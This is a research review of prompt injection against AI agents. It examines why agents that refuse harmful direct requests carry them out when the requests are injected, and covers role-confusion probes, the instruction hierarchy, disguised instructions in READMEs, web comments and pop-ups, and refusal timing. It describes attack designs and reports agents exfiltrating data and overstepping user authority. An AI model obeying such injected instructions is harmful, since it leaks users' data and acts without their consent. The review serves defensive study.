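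Their experiments on Llama 3.3 70B's activations bear more directly on refusal. They trained a simple classifier on these activations to tell malicious user messages from harmless ones of the same length. It was right 95% to 99% of the time on user messages, depending on the layer, but only 50% to 59% on tool descriptions, where guessing would give 50%. Rodríguez and colleagues had found that a harm signal learned in chat still worked fairly well once the model had tools, but in their tests the request stayed in the user's message. Moving the text out of the user's message may therefore disrupt the signal more than adding tools does.

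This would help explain why a refusal doesn't carry over to injected requests, but the evidence is limited. There were only 50 cases, and the classifier may have learned the style of user messages along with their harmfulness. Syed and Yasaei also copied activations between malicious and harmless prompts, and found that those from the later layers affected the output. The information that distinguishes the prompts is therefore present in some form, even though the simple classifier doesn't detect it.

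### Other tests that keep the text fixed

Laddha and colleagues ran a much larger matched test with harmless instructions. In a typical scenario, the model had to produce structured data but received conflicting rules for how to write the names in it, so it could follow only one. They placed the rules in the system message, the user's message, a tool's output and a saved note, and varied the order. The 14 open-weight models showed a consistent but not strong preference for the user's rule over the tool's, following it in about 53% to 79% of the conflicts in which they followed either one.

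Laddha and colleagues also showed that position matters a great deal. When two conflicting lines were in the same message, models followed the first 72% to 95% of the time. When the lines were in separate messages, models followed the earlier one only 23% to 63% of the time. Syed and Yasaei's design changes position as well as channel, because tool descriptions come before the user's message and tool outputs come after it. But position probably doesn't explain why models followed outputs less, because models in Laddha and colleagues' tests more often followed the later message, which would have favoured the outputs.

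The system message again did surprisingly badly when the task was to call a tool or write a file. Every model followed a policy over the competing instruction less often when the policy came first in the system message than when the same labelled text started a user message. The tool descriptions may have contributed, since they sit beside the policy in the system message. By a keyword count, at most 2.9% of replies mentioned a conflict, which suggests that models rarely recognise one when the competing instruction is harmless.

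*The Compliance Gap* (2026) tested instructions about how to carry out a job, such as which step to do first. Moving them between the system message, the user's message and the tool layer had a small effect overall, and their content mattered about four times as much. But models followed only 26% of the instructions in the tool layer, compared with 55% of those placed elsewhere.

Changing only a written label has much less effect than changing the real channel. In *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), a separate group from the RTC-Bench team, labelled the same statement as coming from either a trusted or an untrusted source. When the statement conflicted with the correct action, the label changed what the model did in 5.4% of cases. The effect was small partly because the prompts already contained enough good evidence to identify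 the correct action. A weak response to labels also has some benefit, because an attacker can write a label too.

*When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that coding agents running on current closed models, including Claude Code with Opus 4.8 and Codex with GPT-5.5, mostly rejected harmful operations proposed in tool content but carried them out when the request reached the model as a user message. The wording sometimes differed between the two conditions, but the result agrees with Syed and Yasaei's main finding, and the effect is much larger.

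## How models judge who is speaking

A model can treat a user's request differently from the same request in tool content only if it can tell which text came from whom. One explanation for why injection works is that models often get this wrong and take the injected instruction for their user's. On this account, an agent that stops SSH after reading a forum comment has mistaken the commenter for someone allowed to give that order.

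### Role labels and the instruction hierarchy

A language model receives its context as a single stream of tokens. The software around it inserts markers to show where each message begins and which role it has, such as system, user, assistant or tool. The model has to learn from training what each marker implies.

In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) proposed teaching models to rank instructions by source, with the system message above the user and the user above tool output. They compared existing models to a computer on which every program runs with full privileges. Under their scheme, a lower-ranked instruction is aligned if it fits the higher-ranked ones, and misaligned if it conflicts with them or is unrelated to them. The model should follow aligned instructions and ignore misaligned ones, refusing only when it has no other way to proceed.

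Wallace and colleagues had one model insert instructions into web search results, then trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer as if the insertions weren't there. Together with similar training on other attacks, this improved the model's defence against attempts to extract its system message by 63%. It also improved robustness to jailbreaks, which were not in the training data, by more than 30%.

A model that had learned this lesson perfectly would almost always ignore an injected instruction rather than refuse it, so a low refusal rate under injection can mean that the instruction hierarchy is working. The training also treated every instruction on a web page as misaligned. That suits a search assistant better than a computer-use agent whose user has asked it to follow an installation guide.

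Developers have since adopted the idea widely. OpenAI used it for gpt-oss, and *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) notes that GPT-5's system card describes a chain of command over instruction sources. He et al. point out that ordinary training data also encourage models to follow such a hierarchy, because the replies in that data mostly follow system and user text.

*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tested eight models on conflicting system and user messages. Some favoured the system message, some favoured the user, and for others the channel made no difference. Laddha and colleagues made the ranking explicit by giving each instruction a priority number. Even with only two ranks, their results made it implausible that any of the 14 models they tested followed the ranking as often as 95% of the time.

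Behaviour alone can't show why a model broke the ranking of instruction sources. It may have misidentified the source, or identified it correctly and obeyed anyway.

### Reading a role from the model's activations

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tried to separate these two possibilities with role probes, simple classifiers that predict a role from a model's activations. In normal conversations, the style of a text matches its label (text labeled as the user's also sounds like a user), so a probe trained on them could learn either one.

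Ye and colleagues avoided this by taking 250 passages of ordinary web text for each model and placing every passage inside each of five role labels (system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool). The words were identical across the five versions, so only the effect of the label could tell them apart. For a token with activation h at a given layer, the probe computes

P(role r | h) = exp(w_r · h + b_r) / Σ_s exp(w_s · h + b_s),

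where the weights w and offsets b come from training and the sum runs over all the roles. "Userness" is the probability for the user role and "Toolness" the probability for the tool role. Ye and colleagues accepted a probe only if it also identified roles in real, correctly labelled conversations, which it had never seen in training.

They then relabelled everything in 200 real conversations as tool output. If labels determined Userness, it should have fallen to about zero for the user's messages.

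| Model | Userness, user label | Userness, tool label | Toolness, tool label |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

The wrong label lowered Userness by only 3 to 12 points. Text written by the assistant still scored 85% to 98% on the assistant role when it was inside a tool label. The probes had learned from labels alone, so their response to style is good evidence that style and labels shift the activations in overlapping directions.

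These were chat messages, and the gap between Userness and Toolness was smaller for commands injected into web pages. Across 100 attacks on an agent reading such pages, the injected command averaged 51.1% Userness and 32.5% Toolness.

Position also mattered, at least for the system role. When Ye and colleagues moved gpt-oss-20b's system message from the start of the context to the hundredth token, its system score was only about 5%, while unlabelled text at the start scored close to 100%. Such probe readings don't translate directly into obedience. In Laddha and colleagues' tests, the later of two conflicting messages won in 16 of 26 model settings, whereas the earlier one should win if early text generally inherited the system's authority.

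### How well confusion predicts success

In their main test on agents, Ye and colleagues asked gpt-oss-20b to summarise a web page containing a command to upload a file of credentials to an outside site. They put the same command in 212 different wrappers, some of which labelled the text as coming from the user, a tool or the assistant. They ran 1,000 trials and measured Userness only on the words of the command, not the wrapper.

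In the group of trials with the lowest Userness, the attack succeeded 2% of the time, and in the highest group it succeeded 70% of the time. Some wrappers might simply make better attacks, so Ye and colleagues also fitted a regression that accounts for the declared role:

log-odds of success = −2.16 + 6.01 × Userness + 0.84 (if declared as user) − 0.64 (if declared as tool).

Userness runs from 0 to 1, and a 0.1 increase multiplies the attack's odds of success by e^0.601, or about 1.8, whatever role the wrapper declares. Declaring the user role multiplies the odds by a further 2.3. Userness therefore helps predict success beyond what the attacker's declared role predicts.

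The evidence linking Userness to injection success comes from one unusually susceptible model, gpt-oss-20b. In a separate test with ordinary injections, it followed them 26% of the time, compared with 0% to 2% for the other models. It is unknown whether Userness would distinguish successful injections from failed ones in a model that rarely follows them.

A correlation also doesn't show whether Userness causes the obedience. *CounterSteer* (2026) tested this by steering, or pushing a model's activations along a chosen direction as it runs. On gpt-oss-20b, steering along the role direction changed the attack success rate, and successful attacks had higher Userness than blocked ones at all 12 layers examined. On Qwen3-30B, which is the same size and from the same family as one of Ye and colleagues' models, Userness didn't predict success and steering it had no effect.

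Even on gpt-oss-20b, the injected text looked more like tool output than user text in 96% of the samples. This fits the claim that some models are more likely to follow tool text the more it resembles user text, even when the resemblance is far from complete. It is harder to reconcile with the stronger claim that the model simply mistakes the attacker for its user.

Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, compared a role probe with other internal measures on two newer models, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B. Their probe measured how much the injected text resembled a system message. On Qwen, successful attacks scored higher than harmless prompts in 82% of pairs, and unsuccessful attacks did so in 63%. The difference was much smaller on Gemma, where the figures were 80% and 76%.

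A measure of how far the model's attention moves away from the user's instruction did better. It ranked successful attacks above harmless prompts in 95% of pairs on Qwen and 89% on Gemma. The model's decision may be more closely tied to where its attention goes than to which role the text resembles. However, Gupta and Tembey put the outside content inside the user's message, so the attacks had no tool label to overcome.

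Asking the model directly who sent a text gives mixed support. In *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026), the user quoted a passage from a tool's output and asked whether the user had sent it. In all 1,000 conversations, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-27B denied that the injected passages came from a tool, but they never made this mistake with clean tool output. With a prefix added to the injection, Gemma always answered correctly and Qwen did in 75% of cases, yet a role probe on the models' activations still classified the text as something other than tool output.

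Gupta and Tembey cite work by Dong and colleagues on 634 turns in which Qwen3-8B encountered an injection and a probe flagged it. In 47.0% of them, the model explicitly recognised the risk but took no defensive action, which doesn't look like confusion. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) found that probes built to Dong and colleagues' recipe also flag most clean conversations, but this doesn't undermine the result, because the model had stated the risk in words.

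### What this predicts for refusals

If the model treated an injected instruction exactly as if its user had typed it, the agent would refuse every injected operation that it refuses as a direct request. D would lie entirely inside J, and the carry-over share would be 100%. This confusion could do harm only through operations outside D, which the agent performs when its user asks.

Most of those operations are permission-dependent, and role confusion explains well why agents perform them. A stranger who asks an agent to stop SSH or forward an email lacks only the user's authority, so the agent may comply if it mistakes the stranger for the user. That mistake doesn't help a stranger who asks for ransomware, because the agent would refuse its user too. Role confusion therefore better explains why agents obey ordinary-looking injected instructions than why they would stop refusing flagrantly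 harmful ones.

Ye and colleagues write that a model can resist an injection in only two ways, by perceiving the true role of the text or by recognising a known attack pattern. They leave out ordinary refusal. A model that completely misjudges the speaker could still decline because the request is harmful.

An agent's refusal is often weaker when it has tools than in chat, so its refusal with tools is the relevant one. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) measured an internal refusal signal on harmful requests and found that tools weakened it significantly in four of five models. In all five, a weaker signal predicted an unsafe tool call. If an agent completely mistakes a harmful injected request for its user's, the request may therefore succeed simply because the agent would have done the same for its user.

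A direct test would inject some operations that the agent reliably refuses as direct requests and some that it performs, varying the wrapper around both kinds to raise or lower Userness. Higher Userness should increase compliance for the operations the agent normally performs. For those it refuses, higher Userness should lead to more explicit refusals, because the agent would be answering a request that it might otherwise have ignored as data. If compliance with flagrantly harmful requests also rose, confusion with the user could not be the only cause.

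None of the work on role probes described here includes this test. Ye and colleagues used the same upload command throughout their agent experiment, and a user might have a legitimate reason to want it. The remaining evidence is circumstantial:

- In the 2025 competition, indirect attacks had their smallest advantage for prohibited content, which is the direction the account predicts. But complete confusion would have given them no advantage there at all.
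- Claude Opus 4.6's compliance with every RTC-Bench attack it failed to recognise fits confusion if the model would have performed those operations for its user, which Liao and colleagues didn't test.
- *INFUSE* (2026) describes an agent that found a request to enable SSH inside a data file, called it social engineering and declined. The agent objected to where the request came from. Enabling SSH is a routine thing for a user to ask, so this success depended on judging the speaker correctly.

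A model may comply with a flagrantly harmful request it would otherwise refuse if it mistakes added text for its own reasoning. When Ye and colleagues added text that imitated a model's reasoning, models that had refused nearly all of the same requests often complied. The prediction that agents that refuse direct harmful requests will also refuse injected ones therefore holds only for injected text that the model takes to be the user's.

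### Text inside a screenshot

No role label separates a stranger's comment from the rest of a screenshot, so the model has to rely on visual cues, such as a username and the comment's position under a post. An attacker can imitate many of these cues.

The image format itself seems to act as a crude label for who is speaking. Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026), in *Render Before Reading*, gave six models two conflicting, harmless instructions, one as text and one as a picture of text. All six followed the text more often, by a factor of about 2 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and about 300 for Kimi-K2.6. They could read the pictures, since they followed nearly all the instructions in pictures when there was no competing instruction.

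Zhang and colleagues then turned this into a defence by converting every tool output into an image before the model read it. The table shows attack success rates on AgentDojo. The right-hand columns cover its banking tasks and combine the attacks found by automated search with those found by seven human experts. In these columns, a case counts as a success for the attacker if any of the combined attacks worked.

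| Model | Fixed attacks, text | Fixed attacks, image | Pooled attacks, text | Pooled attacks, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 14.3% | 11.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8% | 0.0% | 19.0% | 16.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.5% | 0.8% | 97.6% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 29.2% | 7.7% | 83.3% | 31.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 50.8% | 12.3% | 77.8% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 90.0% | 49.2% | 100.0% | 97.8% |

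The protection is large for some models and almost absent for others, and it seems to be a by-product of training. Before instruction tuning, Qwen3.5-9B followed 2.4% of injections in text and none in images. Afterwards it followed 69.0% in text and 4.8% in images, presumably because the tuning had taught it to obey text. When Zhang and colleagues trained three other models on harmless instructions presented as images, the success rate of attacks through images rose by 13 to 19 percentage points.

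This matters for computer-use agents because they are trained to act on what they see on a screen. Zhang and colleagues expect such training to narrow the gap between text and images, but they didn't test an agent trained that way. Their defence can't help an agent that already works from screenshots.

Models can also be less likely to refuse a harmful request when it appears in an image. Sansoterra, Zheng and Kumar (2026), in *Seeing Through Conflicts*, tested two Qwen3-VL models on harmful requests written inside images. The smaller model complied with 28.0% of them and the larger one with 4.2%. After the researchers added a system message with safety rules, the rates fell to 13.8% and zero. An agent could therefore be less likely to obey a flagrantly harmful instruction when it appears in a screenshot, but also less likely to refuse it, and neither study measures the net effect for an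 agent.

The added system message told the models to treat any instructions in an image as part of the user's input. That rule is reasonable in a chat where the user uploads the image, but it would make an agent reading a forum treat instructions in a stranger's comment as the user's own request.

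## Injected instructions that look like part of the task

One explanation for the refusal gap is that the harm is harder to see in injected requests, and that it matters little who wrote them. Tests of direct requests often state the harm openly, for example by asking for a hidden backdoor account. Injected instructions usually come with an innocent reason, as in the RTC-Bench forum comment that presents stopping SSH as a step in installing the user's package. An agent can know who wrote such a comment and still see nothing wrong with it.

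The wording of an injected instruction can hide or excuse the harm, and the surrounding task can make the harmful operation look like an ordinary next step. A typical direct request has neither disguise, because the harmful operation is the whole task.

### Telling disguise apart from source

Most comparisons set a blunt request from the user against a disguised one on a page, so they change both the wording and the source of the request. Separating the two effects requires also testing disguised requests from the user. Suppose an agent refuses 80% of blunt user requests and 20% of disguised injected ones. If it refuses 25% of disguised user requests, disguise accounts for 55 points of the 60-point gap and source for 5. If it refuses 75%, disguise accounts for 5 points and source for 55.

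Another test is to inject a bluntly harmful request. If only visible harm matters, the agent should refuse it about as often as it refuses the same request from its user. Silently ignoring the injection doesn't count as refusing it, so the two should be scored separately.

The best tests use operations that are harmful in themselves. If a user gives a false reason for stopping SSH, they have still authorised it, so an agent that complies has done nothing wrong.

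### Pop-ups, messages and emails

Cao and colleagues built VPI-Bench from 306 test cases on imitations of five platforms. In each case the user asks for something harmless, but the screen shows an instruction to do something else, such as upload or delete a private file, or run a script. The agent needs access to the whole computer in 219 cases and only a browser in the other 87. Three language models read the log of each run and voted on whether the agent had attempted and completed the malicious task. On 100 logs that the researchers labelled by hand, the vote matched their labels 98% of the time for attempts and 95% for completion.

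The table gives 2025 attempt rates for two Claude models with control of a computer. Anthropic has since replaced both.

| Platform | User's task | Form of the attack | Sonnet 3.5 attempted | Sonnet 3.7 attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Buy the cheapest glasses | Pop-up | 5.6% | 47.8% |
| Booking.com | Book the cheapest hotel | Pop-up | 17.8% | 59.4% |
| BBC News | Summarise the news | Pop-up | 1.1% | 19.4% |
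| Messenger | Reply to messages | Chat message | 53.9% | 59.0% |
| Email | Reply to or summarise emails | Email | 46.2% | 38.5% |

Recognition also varied by platform. On the pop-up sites, Sonnet 3.5 recognised the attack in 66.5% of cases on the BBC and 64.4% on Booking.com. Its rate on Booking.com was almost four times that of Sonnet 3.7. On Email, both models recognised fewer than 16% of attacks. In more than a third of email cases, Sonnet 3.5 therefore neither attempted nor recognised the attack.

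Booking.com and the BBC are useful to compare because the 60 computer-use cases on each site cover the same malicious tasks and all put the injected instructions in pop-ups. Both models attempted far fewer of the tasks on the BBC site. Cao and colleagues suggest this is because an agent summarising news has no reason to touch the user's files, and because pop-ups are unusual on that site.

How well an injected instruction fits the task can't fully explain whether an agent follows it. Six models, running as browser agents without Anthropic's extra defences, attempted at least 94% of the attacks on each of the three pop-up sites, including the BBC, but only 42% to 57% of those on Email. A poor fit with the task seems to protect an agent only if the agent is already somewhat suspicious of what it reads.

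The email cases allow a closer comparison because the same ten browser attacks appear under two user requests. With three runs of each case, Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted the malicious task in 29 of 30 runs (96.67%) when the user had asked it to reply to emails and in 5 of 30 (16.67%) when the user had asked for a summary. The difference is too large to be chance, but it comes from one model, which has also since been replaced.

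Its meaning is less certain. Most of these attacks tell the agent to send an email containing private data, and replying to messages also involves sending email. But a user who says "reply to my emails" has also given the agent permission to send messages and, arguably, to deal with what people ask for. The change of task may therefore have both improved the disguise and widened what the agent appeared to be authorised to do. UI-TARS, a small model trained to operate screens, shows why these two effects are hard to separate. While replying to messages, it found a request for the user's bank details, treated it as an item needing attention and planned to look up the account number.

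Cao and colleagues also tried a system message telling agents to obey only instructions that fit the user's original intent. It lowered attack rates for some combinations of model and platform and raised them for others, with no clear benefit overall. Such a rule can't do much against injected instructions that appear to fit that intent.

### Instructions in project documentation

When a user asks an agent to install software, following the project's instructions is the task. In *You Told Me to Do It*, Kao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how far an attacker can exploit that. They collected 500 README files (projects' introductory documents) from GitHub, 100 for each of five programming languages. In each file's setup or requirements section, they added an instruction that would send a private file to an outside server.

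The computer-use agent was Claude Sonnet 3.7, which was already an old model when the paper appeared in March 2026. A run counted as a successful attack only if the private data reached the server. The main results average three random samples of 200 files, and success rates reached 85%.

The researchers phrased the instruction as a command, a suggestion, a company policy or a request from a teammate. Plain commands succeeded most often. The agent refused suggestions more often and, according to its logs, also skipped some as optional. The success of plain commands is still consistent with the disguise explanation, because commands blend in with installation guides, which consist largely of them, and none of the four versions stated that the purpose was theft.

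The instruction's position in the file made little difference. Moving it to a linked page helped the attacker, but the attack's success rate fell once the agent had to follow more than two links. Kao and colleagues interpret this drop as growing caution, although following more links also gives the agent more chances to fail.

The kind of operation mattered much more. Across all link depths, the agent copied the file to the server with a shell command in 34 of 42 trials, but emailed it to an outsider in only 8 of 42. It refused the email version far more often. Both operations send the private file off the machine, so the agent was responding more to the form of the operation than to its consequence. Kao and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to treat email, but not file transfers, as risky.

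That conclusion seems to conflict with VPI-Bench, where the same model attempted 38.5% of the attacks that arrived by email. How well the injected instruction fits the task may explain the difference, since sending an email is unusual when installing software but normal when clearing an inbox. However, there were only seven trials at each link depth, and the two benchmarks differ in many other ways.

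Fifteen people with some experience of README files each reviewed three, and none identified the injected instruction as suspicious. They had been asked to improve the documents' clarity, so this is weak evidence of what a security review would catch. Even when asked whether the files were safe, Sonnet 3.7 flagged only about 30% of those with an instruction in the text and none of those where the instruction was behind a link.

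GPT-4o, by contrast, flagged about 90% of the files with an instruction in the text. But in a separate simulation with 150 files, all four models tested, including GPT-4o, called a function that would leak private data at least 46% of the time. If those files were comparable, GPT-4o could often detect the danger when asked but went ahead anyway while doing a task, which the instructions' disguise alone would not explain.

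### Comments that promise a better result

In *Mind the Web*, Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) planted comments on a travel website they had built, and gave four browser agents ordinary jobs such as summarising a page. (This is a different team from the one behind *Agents of Chaos*.) In the comments, they claimed that some extra step would give a fuller or more accurate result. One agent, Do Browser, joined the attacker's video meeting with the user's camera and microphone on, and its stated reason was to "get a better summary". Another, Browser Use, opened a system file on the user's machine and submitted the contents to the attacker's site.

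In 20 trials for each combination of attack and model, Browser Use carried out the attacker's goal 80% to 100% of the time. The models included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, both long since replaced. The researchers sometimes reworded the harder attacks to suit a model, so the rates include attacks already adjusted to work. They also didn't test a matching set of blunt comments, so the results don't show how much the promise of a better summary contributed.

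Shapira and colleagues' observations of OpenAI's Operator come closer to a comparison. Operator was less likely to warn of a possible injection or ask for confirmation when a comment recommended a step than when a comment ordered it. In the README study, by contrast, orders worked better than suggestions. Both results make sense if injections work best when their wording fits the setting, because readers expect orders in an installation guide and advice in a visitor's comment. But Shapira and colleagues give no counts for their Operator observation, and the warnings may have come from a detector outside the model.

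The user's wording mattered too. Operator posted an embarrassing comment from the user's account after the user asked it to handle the summary from start to finish without supervision. When the request left out that phrase, it was much harder to get Operator to post anything without asking first. Again, a vague request that gave the agent a lot of freedom made the extra step easier to mistake for something the user wanted.

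### Changing the disguise and keeping the source

A few experiments keep the malicious text in one place and vary how closely it relates to the user's task. The most direct is by Patlan, Hebbar and colleagues (2025), in *Context manipulation attacks*. Their attacker always wanted the same thing, the user's name, address and date of birth sent to an outside site, while the agent worked on 45 ordinary web tasks. The injected steps came in three forms:

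- **Unrelated.** The text simply tells the agent to send the data.
- **On topic.** The text first connects itself to the subject of the user's task.
- **Chained.** The text adds an intermediate step that seems to require the data. For a recipe search, the agent looks for nearby restaurants, then looks up the user's address to find the closest, then sends it off.

Browser Use sent the data in 19% of cases when the injected steps were unrelated to the task, 31% when they were on topic and 63% when they were chained. For Agent-E, which has a separate planning component, the rate rose from 20.6% with on-topic steps to 46% with chained ones. The source and goal of the injections stayed the same, so the rise must come from the content of the injected text.

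These results are limited evidence about injections in web pages, because Patlan and colleagues wrote the steps directly into the agent's stored memory or plan, where it would tend to treat them as its own. Both agents ran on GPT-4o, and a language model tailored each injection to what the agent was doing, which a stranger leaving a comment on a web page could not do. The figures count successful attacks, so they don't show how often the agents explicitly refused.

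Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, put injected instructions in fields that an attacker could realistically edit, on copies of six popular websites. An attack succeeded if the agent clicked through to the attacker's site. Across 630 combinations of task and attack, the success rate ranged from 13% for GPT-5 to 43% for DeepSeek-R1. In a separate experiment, they made the injected text refer to the user's task, for instance by naming the event that the user had asked about. This small change raised the success rate by up to nearly six times. The type of element also mattered, with buttons working more than three times as well as links.

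Current models still show the pattern. In *On Task, Off Track*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested seven models in September 2026 on AgentDojo and a newer benchmark, AgentDyn. They inserted instructions at the same points in tool outputs, with no added persuasion. Some instructions asked for something unrelated, such as changing the user's password during a payment task. Others asked for the user's own task with an error, such as making the payment on the wrong date, or with a harmful change, such as making a larger payment. The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded.

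| Model | AgentDojo: unrelated | AgentDojo: error | AgentDojo: harmful | AgentDyn: unrelated | AgentDyn: error | AgentDyn: harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.5% | 7.5% | 2.8% | 0.0% | 16.5% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.5% | 10.9% | 4.1% | 1.0% | 16.8% | 4.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.3% | 32.4% | 5.7% | 2.1% | 32.0% | 14.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 1.5% | 16.4% | 8.3% | 0.0% | 35.3% | 11.8% |
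| GLM-5.3 | 4.4% | 27.6% | 12.8% | 0.0% | 41.0% | 17.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 5.9% | 32.2% | 8.3% | 1.0% | 43.4% | 10.4% |
| Meta SecAlign 70B | 1.6% | 21.5% | 5.2% | 6.3% | 31.6% | 21.1% |

Every model was more vulnerable to injected instructions that were close to its task. A model that seems to almost always resist instructions to change a password or send an unrelated invitation may still put the wrong date on a payment because of an instruction on a page.

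Gong and colleagues point out that this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of disguise, because the attacker's goal changes along with its closeness to the task. The scoring also differs. For unrelated goals, a program checks whether the account or file changed, while for most of the others it checks only that the agent made the expected call. An agent may also read a new payment date as information about the task and never decide whether to obey an instruction.

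The gap between errors and harmful changes is more informative about refusals. Both stay close to the task and face the same kind of check, yet all seven models followed the harmful instructions less often on both benchmarks. Models therefore seem to recognize some harm even when an injected instruction fits the task well.

*Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) makes the related point that tests of other factors can be accidentally affected by how well the injected instruction fits the task. Forwarding a financial report to a supposed regulator seems a natural next step for an agent summarising that report, but adding a hidden recipient does not seem natural for an agent writing a thank-you note. Two benchmarks that pair tasks and injections differently will give different attack rates even if the agents treat the source of the instructions in the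 same way.

### Blunt strangers and disguised users

The unrelated instructions in these experiments are the closest to blunt injections, and they mostly failed, as the disguise explanation predicts. But a user might well want to change a password, so the agents had no obvious harm to refuse. They may have ignored the instruction because it was unrelated to the task.

*Skill-Inject* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) tested more harmful operations by planting instructions in skill files. Its "obvious" set contains 30 injections that an agent should never carry out, including some that amount to ransomware. For most of the models tested, more than half of these injections succeeded at least once in five varied attempts. They should have failed if agents reliably refused actions that are harmful in themselves.

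The label "obvious" refers to the injection's effect, but the wording can still mislead. The ransomware example is written as a data-security procedure and placed among ordinary guidelines for writing Python, whereas a blunt version would state the criminal purpose. Skill files are also a more trusted channel than forum comments because they consist of instructions that the agent is supposed to follow.

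*Intent Laundering* (2026) provides a method for testing disguised user requests in chat. It removes the alarming vocabulary from harmful requests, keeps the malicious aim and all the relevant details, and compares the model's responses to the two versions. It does this because common safety test sets overuse such vocabulary, so a high refusal rate on them may partly measure a reaction to certain words. Testing both versions of each request in the user's message and on a web page would give the four refusal rates needed to compare direct and injected requests.

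The DTap benchmark comes closest to supplying them for agents. Its agents nearly always refused harmful goals stated as plain user requests but complied more often when an automated attacker disguised them. On Windows tasks, the disguised requests succeeded more often when they came from the user than from outside content. Syed and Yasaei's matched texts suggest the same for most models. Injecting an instruction seems to make these models less likely to follow it, but disguising the instruction more than offsets that effect.

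Disguise still doesn't explain every failure. *One Skill, Two Masters* (2026) compared three ways of planting harm in a skill for Claude Sonnet 5.5. The method that aroused the least suspicion, in 6.0% of trials, caused harm only 12.94% of the time. In one of those runs, the agent did the user's job without using the skill. The most effective method caused harm 71.76% of the time, even though the agent voiced suspicion in 50.4% of trials. The two measures use different units, so they don't show how often the agent went ahead despite its suspicion. But they show that a method can often succeed even if it often arouses suspicion, provided the attack is in something the agent needs for its task.

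## When in a run agents refuse

An agent receives a user's request before it has done anything, but it usually encounters an injected instruction later, after it has opened a few pages and started clicking. This difference in timing might explain the gap between refusals of direct and injected requests. Agents may check for harm when they receive the task and seldom check again, in which case they would usually miss a harmful instruction that appears midway, regardless of who wrote it.

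If that is right, agents should refuse mostly at the start of a run, and injections should work better late in a run than on the first screen. A harmful request that the user adds halfway through a run should also succeed more often than the same request in the opening message.

Agents tend to continue with a task once they are given it. *Just Do It!?* tested nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, on 90 desktop tasks that they had reason to question. On average, they pursued the goal regardless of feasibility, safety or context 80.8% of the time. The result doesn't show when in a run the agents stop checking for such problems.

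### Where refusals fall in OS-Blind

The main evidence for the timing explanation comes from *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* and its benchmark, OS-Blind, which has 300 hand-written desktop tasks. In each task, the user's instruction sounds harmless, and the hazard is in what the agent finds or produces while carrying it out. In one, the user asks the agent to copy feedback from a text file into a student's essay, but the file contains abuse.

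The researchers ran each task three times and counted it as harmful if any run caused harm. By that measure, the open-source agents working alone did harm in more than 90% of tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 73.0% and Claude Opus 4.5 in 48.0%. The researchers then rewrote the tasks as openly malicious requests, leaving out 50 in which a pop-up appears during the run. The table gives the share of the remaining 250 tasks in which the agent did harm.

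| Agent | Harmless wording | Openly malicious wording |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.8% | 9.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 48.8% | 5.6% |
| CoAct-1 | 93.2% | 39.6% |
| UI-TARS with MirrorGuard | 46.0% | 34.8% |

(In CoAct-1, GPT-5 plans the work and Sonnet 4.5 operates the screen. MirrorGuard is a safety system that assesses the agent's reasoning at every step.)

The Claude models did far less harm when the request was rewritten to be openly malicious. But the rewriting makes the harm explicit and also moves the evidence of it to the start of the run, so the disguise and timing explanations both predict the drop in harm.

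When Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.5 refused, it almost always did so at the first step, under either wording. After the fifth step, they refused only one or two tasks per step. The researchers conclude that safety training mainly affects how the model responds when it first sees a task, and rarely affects what it does later. UI-TARS with MirrorGuard checks every step and, as one would expect, often refused at the second or third step instead.

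However, at the first step the agent sees both the instruction and the opening screenshot, which in some tasks already shows a betting site or a phishing email. Since the instruction sounded harmless, many of the first-step refusals were probably reactions to the screen. Agents could check an injected instruction on the opening screen in the same way.

The distribution of refusals also depends on when the hazards appear. Suppose the hazard is visible on the first screen in 90 tasks and at the sixth step in 10, and the agent refuses half the time when it sees one. It would refuse 45 tasks at the first step and 5 at the sixth. It would look as if the agent had mostly stopped checking for hazards after the first step, even though it was just as likely to refuse a visible hazard at the sixth. The late refusals may not be negligible. The Claude agents had up to 15 steps, so one or two refusals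 at each of the last ten steps could add up to 10 to 20.

Most of OS-Blind's hazards are not injected commands but things like phishing sites, confidential documents, forged receipts and software licences with abusive terms. Some tasks are borderline because the user tells the agent to follow an email or a project's README that contains malicious instructions. Only the 50 pop-up tasks are clear cases of injection, and OS-Blind had to leave them out of its timing analysis.

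Those pop-ups appear while the agent is working, so they test the explanation fairly directly. Sonnet 4.5 clicked the option to trust the pop-up in 94% of the tasks, but Opus 4.5 did so in 44%. At the fourth step of one run, a dialog prompted Opus to authorise a change. Opus said the dialog looked malicious, ignored it and went on with the user's task. So at least one of the two models could still check a screen in the middle of a run.

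### Splitting a task into subtasks

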